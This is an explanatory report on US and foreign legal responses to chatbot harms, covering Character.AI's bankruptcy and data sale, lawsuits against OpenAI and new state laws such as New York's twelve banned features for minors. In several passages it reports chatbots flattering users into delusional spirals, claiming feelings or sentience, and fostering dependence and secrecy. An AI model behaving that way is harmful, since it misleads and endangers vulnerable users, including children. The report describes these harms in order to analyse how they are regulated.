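The Federal Trade Commission has moved more slowly. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and limit companion chatbots' effects on children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, but it has not announced charges against either.

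### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." The lawsuits were only part of the problem, as the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

#### What it means for people with claims

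A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private suits against the company. Someone with an unsettled claim has to submit it to the bankruptcy court by a deadline, even if they have never sued. Stretto, the firm handling claims in this case, publishes court documents and deadlines on its website. Government suits to stop illegal conduct can usually continue, and the pause doesn't normally protect other defendants, such as the company's founders.

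Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge approves the sale, someone the chatbot harmed in 2025 generally couldn't sue the new owner for that harm and would have to seek payment from the old company.

People harmed by Character.ai may not have much money to share. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs is to buy the app and brand for that price. Disney will pay another $20 million to license some of the technology, bringing the total to $44.7 million in cash. Seven awards the size of the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google would use up nearly all of it. The costs of running the company during bankruptcy must be paid before injured people's claims, and if losses continued at the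 same rate until the planned closing on December 31, they would equal about half the cash. Insurance could add to what injured people receive.

#### What happens to the chats

Character.AI's records cover more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belong to people who gave an age under 18. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the records include IP addresses, risk scores the company assigned to some users, and conversations about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists.

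Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general told the court what they would expect of any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists their conditions, which include:

- age checks that don't rely on the birthday a user enters
- limits on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers
- crisis safeguards
- a chance for every user to delete their data before the sale
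- no use of chats to train models beyond what users agreed to

Several of these conditions would turn Character.AI's voluntary safety measures into obligations. The states warned that a buyer could otherwise reverse the company's ban on minors' chats. They had been negotiating such terms with Character.AI before it went bankrupt, but had not reached an agreement. The company's 48-page draft sale contract included none of the states' nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

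Smirks and Pangs was formed on November 13, and Character.AI chose it as opening bidder the next day. The coalition, by then 42 attorneys general, objected that the deal didn't require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. The policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But Bot Mutiny argues that the policy didn't rule out transferring data. The distinction between selling and transferring matters because a company that sells its whole business may be allowed to pass on customer records that it couldn't sell separately.

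The states won some concessions. The court ordered that an independent privacy ombudsman be appointed to review the sale, and Character.AI revealed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bidder, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. When the company announced the winning bids on December 2, it said the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. Chats will move with the app for adults so that adults can keep using their characters, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney's license doesn't include chats.

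This won't protect every child. The states argue that Character.AI did so little to check ages from 2022 to 2025 that it probably recorded many minors as adults. Those minors' chats would go to the buyer with the adults' chats. The announcement also includes no plan for the minors' records that stay behind. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence that a family needs, so the court should let families get copies first.

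Deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model learned from it. The states have asked the judge to exclude from the sale any models trained on the most sensitive data. Jones cites two precedents in which the Federal Trade Commission made the weight-loss company WW and the photo app maker Everalbum destroy algorithms built with improperly collected data. The same order here could leave the buyer without a working product and the creditors with less money. Character.AI says it kept records of where each model's training data came from, which might allow a narrower order.

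The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. Users who don't want the new owner to have their chats should delete their accounts before the sale closes. Anyone who may have a claim should download their history and ask a lawyer before deleting anything, because courts can penalize people for destroying evidence.

### What changes could a court order?

Tech Justice Law, which published a report called *Designing Technology Remedies* in May 2026, wants courts to change products as well as award money. It helped bring the Raine suit, which asks for a detailed list of changes. OpenAI has since made some of them on its own, at least in part:

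| What Raine's parents asked the court to order | What OpenAI has done since |
|---|---|
| Age verification | Estimates users' ages, and asks for proof from adults it mistakes for minors |
| Parental consent and controls | Offers optional controls |
| Alerts to parents about suicidal thoughts | Sends alerts to linked parents, though not reliably in outside tests |
| An automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm | Trains ChatGPT to refuse details and suggest help |
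| Refusals that users can't get around | Newer models do better in tests |
| Warnings about dependence | Shows break reminders in some long chats |
| Audits every three months by an independent monitor | No court-supervised audits |

OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the parents sued. The timing suggests that the suit and its publicity at least sped up the change. Character.AI didn't end open-ended chats for minors until a year after Garcia sued. By then it also faced state investigations, some prompted by her case, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes.

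A court order would be more dependable than these voluntary changes, because a company that broke it could face penalties. But a poorly designed order could also do harm, for instance by cutting off frightened people who have nobody else to talk to. Companies now replace models every few months, so an order that dictated exact wording would soon be out of date. The audits are probably the most valuable item on the list. A judge could require OpenAI to meet a safety standard and publish the results, and leave the engineering to the company.

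Private plaintiffs may struggle to get a court order requiring design changes. Courts often want proof that the order would protect the plaintiff from future harm, and someone who has died or stopped using ChatGPT is no longer at risk from it. A family that accepts a settlement also gives up the chance of a ruling. States are better placed to win design changes because they sue on behalf of everyone who still uses the product.

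Lawsuits may also force OpenAI to hand over test results, internal warnings and the exact dates of changes to its models. Researchers could use these to study whether the changes made people ill. But companies often ask judges to keep such documents secret, and settlements can keep them that way. Plaintiffs could refuse to settle unless the company publishes safety data, although some would have to accept less money in return.

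### People whom lawsuits don't help much

Courts find it easiest to put a dollar value on losses such as wages and hospital bills. For example, a woman might spend six weeks convinced that her chatbot is conscious, then recover with a friend's help. She may have been terrified and humiliated but have only $3,000 in therapy bills. She can claim for emotional suffering, but proving that the chatbot caused it would take psychiatric experts, who could easily cost more than a jury would award. Injury lawyers in the United States usually work for a share of the winnings, so many would turn her down.

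Coordinating the cases lowers these costs, since plaintiffs can share documents and some experts. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a whole group, could lower them further. Class actions suit claims about data collection better than claims about psychosis, because each person became ill in a different way. A mother and her two children filed a claim about data collection against OpenAI in October 2026.

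Relatives have even fewer options. Simpson predicts that people will sue chatbot companies for "alienation of affection" when a spouse leaves them for a chatbot, but most states, including California, have abolished that claim. A husband may be able to sue over the loss of his wife's companionship if she was injured, but generally not if she preferred ChatGPT to him. Users who grieved for GPT-4o have an even weaker case, since a company is normally free to retire a product.

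A lawsuit can also hurt the person who brings it. The company's lawyers may read years of private chats and psychiatric records, looking for another explanation for the harm. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that in the Raine case, OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service. A recovering person might reasonably decide not to go through this for a modest award.

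People deciding whether to sue have a limited time to do so. California generally allows two years to sue over a personal injury, and other states set different limits. Children usually get extra time, though parents suing over a child's death may not.

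## What do new laws require of chatbot companies?

Most of the new laws require chatbot companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. In 2027, New York will also ban twelve kinds of chatbot behavior with minors, and California will require companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot. The laws add much less protection for adults than for children, and none of the five laws compared below mentions delusions.

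*State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists 18 laws on companion chatbots or AI therapy that 16 states had passed by October 25, 2026. The true number may be higher because Moen counted only laws available from an official source. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states this year.

| Law | In force | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty or award | What an adult gains |
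|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | November 2025 | Attorney general | $15,000 a day | Crisis referrals and regular notices |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Injured users, by suing | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Crisis referrals, some notices and a right to sue |
| New York S9051B | January 2027 | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation, plus damages | The child's version, until the company checks their age |
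| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Public prosecutors and harmed children | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation, plus damages | Very little |
| Illinois's AI therapy law | August 2025 | State licensing department | $10,000 per violation | The same as a child |

### Notices and crisis referrals

New York was the first state to set safety rules for AI companions, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires companies to make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" and refer users at risk to a service such as the 988 hotline. Companies must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must give this notice at the start of a conversation, though they need to do so only once a day,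 and repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has a similar crisis rule and requires companies to publish their protocols online. Adults get a notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking it was human. Users the company knows are minors always get the notice, and a reminder every three hours to take a break.

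The two laws define a companion chatbot differently. New York's law, like Hawaii's, covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship." It exempts products designed and marketed mainly for research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT isn't covered. California's law covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs," unless people use them only for tasks such as customer service. ChatGPT probably fits that definition. The technology site Built In counts it as a companion chatbot when people use it for personal conversations.

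SB 243 does more for adults than the other laws because anyone injured by a violation can sue and recover legal fees. Lawyers might take small cases they would otherwise turn down if the company has to pay their fees. But the plaintiff must show that the company broke one of the law's few rules, none of which prohibits flattering an adult into a delusion. A company could show a notice every three hours, follow both laws, and still leave someone like Allan Brooks in a three-week delusional spiral.

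There is little evidence on whether companies comply. Anthropic publishes a crisis protocol of the kind California requires. Common Sense Media's testers saw no break reminders in three-hour ChatGPT sessions, but the sessions may have ended just before one was due, and SB 243 doesn't specify whether opening a new chat resets the time until the next reminder. More worryingly, some replies about suicide and self-harm didn't include a hotline number. California requires a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, although the testers weren't applying the law's definition.

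From July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The figure will include false alarms and won't show whether anyone called a hotline.

### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026. The state Assembly had passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot with these features may:

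1. suggest that it is human, is alive or "experiences human emotions"
2. imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. present its replies as "personal opinions or emotional appeals"
4. "engage in flattery or sycophancy"
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted
6. use health or personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
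7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship in some other way that the attorney general has banned by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
11. put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety rules
12. produce sexually explicit material

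The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs," which includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attorney general can also ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Families can't sue under this law, but it cancels contract terms that limit a company's liability for breaking it.

Researchers have documented several of these behaviors, including flattery and claims of sentience, in the chat logs of people who reported harm. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the attorney general's office, which is responsible for enforcing the bill, helped write it.

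#### Vague terms

In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, repeats the Forum's example of a chatbot telling a child who admits something difficult, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The reply could be encouragement or illegal flattery.

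The law applies if a feature produces a banned reply "at any point," so a single reply might be a violation. If 100,000 minors in New York each received ten replies a day, and one reply in 1,000 broke the rules, a court that counted each of those replies separately would find 1,000 violations a day, with daily penalties of up to $25 million. No current model is reliable enough to rule this out. An attorney general would probably pursue patterns rather than isolated replies, but the law doesn't require this. California's new law has a clearer rule against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context," and requires only reasonable measures to prevent it.

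The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn them. The same problem could arise with suicide. OpenAI's safety summaries let ChatGPT take into account that a user was in danger in a recent conversation, but New York's rule might not allow this because, unlike California's, it has no exception for safety. The attorney general should clarify this before January, because a chatbot that can't use a suicidal message from the day before could miss a crisis.

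#### Free speech

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. Courts haven't settled whether chatbot output is speech. If it is, a state usually has to show that a content-based restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2011 the Supreme Court used that test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it applied an easier test and upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites, because states have more power to keep sexual material from children.

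New York's ban on sexually explicit material is therefore probably the easiest to defend, and its ban on "personal opinions" the hardest. Supporters could argue that the state is regulating how a product behaves rather than what ideas children may hear. If a court rejected that argument for one feature, the rest of the law could survive.

#### Useful tools

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would cover homework tutors, accessibility tools and coding assistants. The final law exempts chatbots for customer service and research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so a coding assistant that discusses only code is exempt. A general-purpose assistant that helps with homework isn't, though its maker could keep it available to minors by removing the banned features.

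California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had a similar worry when he vetoed AB 1064 in 2025. In his veto message, included in a California Legislature bill analysis, he supported protecting children but feared that such broad restrictions could bar minors from chatbots altogether. Teenagers who use ChatGPT to learn chemistry would lose a useful tool, but that risk is a weak reason to let the chatbot claim to love them.

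### Age checks as a legal duty

Under S9051B, every user in New York gets the child's version until the company has checked their age using an approved method. Typing in a birthday isn't enough. The company must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must normally delete the information right after the check. An adult who would prefer a chatbot that doesn't flatter them or claim to have feelings could keep the child's version by declining to prove their age.

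The age check won't protect every child, because the law restricts the features only for users whom the company knows to be minors or whose age it hasn't checked. If an approved method wrongly classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the company can lawfully give them the adult version.

California's SB 1119 uses a less intrusive method. Companies must rely mainly on an age signal that phones, computers and app stores send under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act. The signal is based on the age the account holder enters when setting up the device. A company that doesn't want to determine ages can treat everyone as a child.

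ITIF proposes something similar but voluntary. Parents could turn on a "trustworthy child flag" once on each device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. ITIF argues that checking everyone's age would inconvenience adults and make companies collect more personal information, while parental controls would let each family choose its own rules. ITIF also opposes time limits, bans on chatbots for minors and laws that "scapegoat sycophancy." It supports some regulation, including rules for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts.

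A voluntary flag protects only children whose parents turn it on. Jane Doe, the Texas mother who testified to the Senate, used parental controls and screen-time limits, but she says Character.AI still harmed her son. ITIF's advice on sycophancy also fits poorly with the experiments in which a flattering chatbot made people more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize.

ITIF is right about privacy, though, because no state can be certain of every child's age without demanding proof of age from every adult. California's device signal seems a reasonable compromise because it requires little from adults, even though it will miss a child who borrows a parent's laptop.

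### California's risk assessments and audits

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law," on September 10, 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the law probably covers ChatGPT. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess foreseeable dangers to children, including severe psychological harm, and take steps to "reasonably mitigate" them. It must also explain how it tested for each kind of harm.

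A risk assessment helps prevent a harm only if the company tests for it. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release but had no launch test for sycophancy. SB 1119 would make such an omission harder because it requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children. Flattery is one of fourteen behaviors the bill lists, along with claiming to be conscious, simulating romance, discouraging breaks and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

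Companies that allow minors must also set these defaults, which only a parent can change:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with an exception for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has effective safeguards
- no push notifications
- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day

These limits are much stronger than a reminder that a teenager can dismiss. ITIF opposes writing time limits into law. The trial evidence for time limits is indirect because it comes from adults who stopped using AI altogether.

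If a child seems to be in imminent danger of suicide, the company must either alert a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Those records could help families such as Megan Garcia's.

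#### Who checks the company's work

Companies must have their first independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably includes a business the size of Character.AI, don't need an audit until 2032. The law doesn't require companies to pass, but the auditor must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements. The lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. The public will see only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can get the full report only "for cause."

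Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently left memory on for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. Children and their parents can also sue for actual harm, but a claim for emotional harm requires "serious emotional distress."

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions published by CalMatters (2026) would have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors, allowed punitive damages, and required that the attorney general automatically receive full audit reports. In April, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026) objected that some duties in a bill about children would apply to adult users. The final law limits most of its protections to children, so adults benefit mainly if a company improves its chatbot for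 everyone.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward them, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties don't begin until July 1. For those six months, California law would no longer require break reminders for children, though companies should keep showing them.

### Limits on AI therapy

Illinois restricts AI therapy for patients of all ages. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, no one may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" through AI unless a licensed professional conducts them. Therapists can use AI for scheduling and notes, but they can't let it make treatment decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states."

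The ban's scope is unclear. The law defines therapy as a service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which could describe any comforting conversation. But it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist. The law could therefore keep a product like Therabot, which reduced depression in a randomized trial, out of Illinois while people there continue to confide in ChatGPT. Supporters can reply that a company with good trial results should seek approval as a medical device. SB 1119 exempts approved and regulated products of that kind, but Illinois's law doesn't.

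According to Moen, Nevada bars AI companies from presenting a chatbot as a therapist or programming it specifically to provide mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Tennessee bans only the claim that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and it bars companies from selling what users tell the chatbots.

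These differences help explain why the counts differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Colorado and Maine, which are not among Moen's six states, and leaves out Utah. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a California bill that would have let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy. Moen reports that the governor vetoed it.

No published study appears to have measured whether these laws protect patients. In 2026, months after the Illinois and Nevada laws took effect, Hengesbach and Winters could still talk to "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, but their tests weren't designed to show what was available in those two states.

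### The same message from a teenager and an adult

Suppose a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old each tell a general-purpose assistant, "You're my only friend." Neither mentions suicide. If each lived in the state concerned, the laws would probably require the following:

| Law | For the 15-year-old | For the 40-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | A notice each day and every three hours, if the assistant counts as a companion | The same |
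| California SB 243, through 2026 | If the company knows their age, a notice that it is AI and a break reminder every three hours | A notice only if a reasonable person would think it was human |
| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | No claim of friendship or feelings, no flattery, and no use of the remark in a later session | The same until the company checks their age, then nothing |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Measures against emotional reliance, regular AI notices, no memory by default and a two-hour daily limit | Nothing, unless the company treats everyone as a child |
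| Illinois's therapy law | Nothing, unless the company offers therapy | The same |

In New York, the assistant couldn't tell the teenager, "I'm your friend too." Even "I'm glad you told me" might count as claiming to feel an emotion. The assistant could probably ask about the teenager's loneliness, since the teenager raised the subject, and suggest talking to someone at school.

None of the laws requires that suggestion. They restrict how the assistant presents itself, but a company could comply with an unemotional reply that leaves the teenager just as alone. The 40-year-old may be equally isolated, but once the company has checked their age, neither of the 2027 laws would stop the assistant from replying that it loves them.

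### What Congress has proposed

Congress hasn't passed a law specifically about these harms. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, had not become law by the end of November 2026. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check the age of every chatbot user. As introduced, it would also make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. Its age checks would protect more children than a voluntary flag, but every adult who wanted to use ChatGPT would have to give up some privacy.

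The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off notifications. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation calls the bill flawed but supports its emphasis on parental choice.

#### A duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a federal duty of care. Companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots for such harm and publish the results. If a child were hurt, a court could ask whether the company had done what a careful company would do.

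The group argues that voluntary promises aren't enough, because big AI companies have kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. A general duty could also stay effective longer than a list of banned phrases. If next year's chatbots made children dependent in a new way, a company couldn't defend itself by saying that the law didn't specifically ban it.

The main objection to the proposed federal duty is that a company wouldn't know in advance which precautions a court would consider reasonable, so it might block harmless conversations to be safe. Publishing clear testing standards would reduce this problem. Plaintiffs can already sue for negligence, but a federal duty could settle that chatbot companies owe children this care and let regulators act before anyone is hurt. The proposal wouldn't help adults. California's legislators removed a similar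 duty from SB 1119.

#### Attempts to override the states

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order can't repeal those laws by itself, but it also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety. Such a law would be more likely to override protections for adults, such as the notices in New York's 2025 law.

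Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months after the order, Illinois and other states were regulating AI more.

ITIF warns that a patchwork of state rules will be hard for companies to follow and may still fail to protect children. State rules do differ. California accepts reasonable measures where New York bans a behavior outright, and their rules for checking ages also differ. A single federal standard would be simpler, but until Congress passes one, overriding the states would mostly replace several sets of rules with none. Companies can already reduce the burden by applying the strictest rule everywhere, although people in other states would then live with limits their own legislators never chose.

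### Rules in other countries

China has rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The final rules appear to have taken effect in July 2026. No American law discussed here requires a human to take over. Human intervention could save lives, but it also lets a company's staff read and enter a private conversation, in a country where the government already monitors online speech closely.

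Australia relies on industry codes that its online safety regulator can enforce. Since March 2026, the codes have required companion chatbot services to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages suicide or self-harm, using age checks where necessary. They address harmful content more than emotional dependence, and mainly protect minors.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share content with one another. But it was written mainly for social media and search engines, so a chatbot that only talks privately to one person can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap by applying the act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots, though those rules wouldn't cover ordinary flattery, which is legal.

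The European Union gives adults more protection than most American states do. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The ban on manipulation could apply to a companion app that uses guilt to keep a lonely adult from leaving, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely, and keeping someone chatting for a few extra messages probably wouldn't qualify.

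A separate EU directive may matter more to people who become ill. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health." It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the damage if the claimant shows this is likely. An adult with chatbot-related psychosis would still need medical evidence, but wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. Each member country has to write the directive into its own law, so the help available will depend partly on where the person lives.
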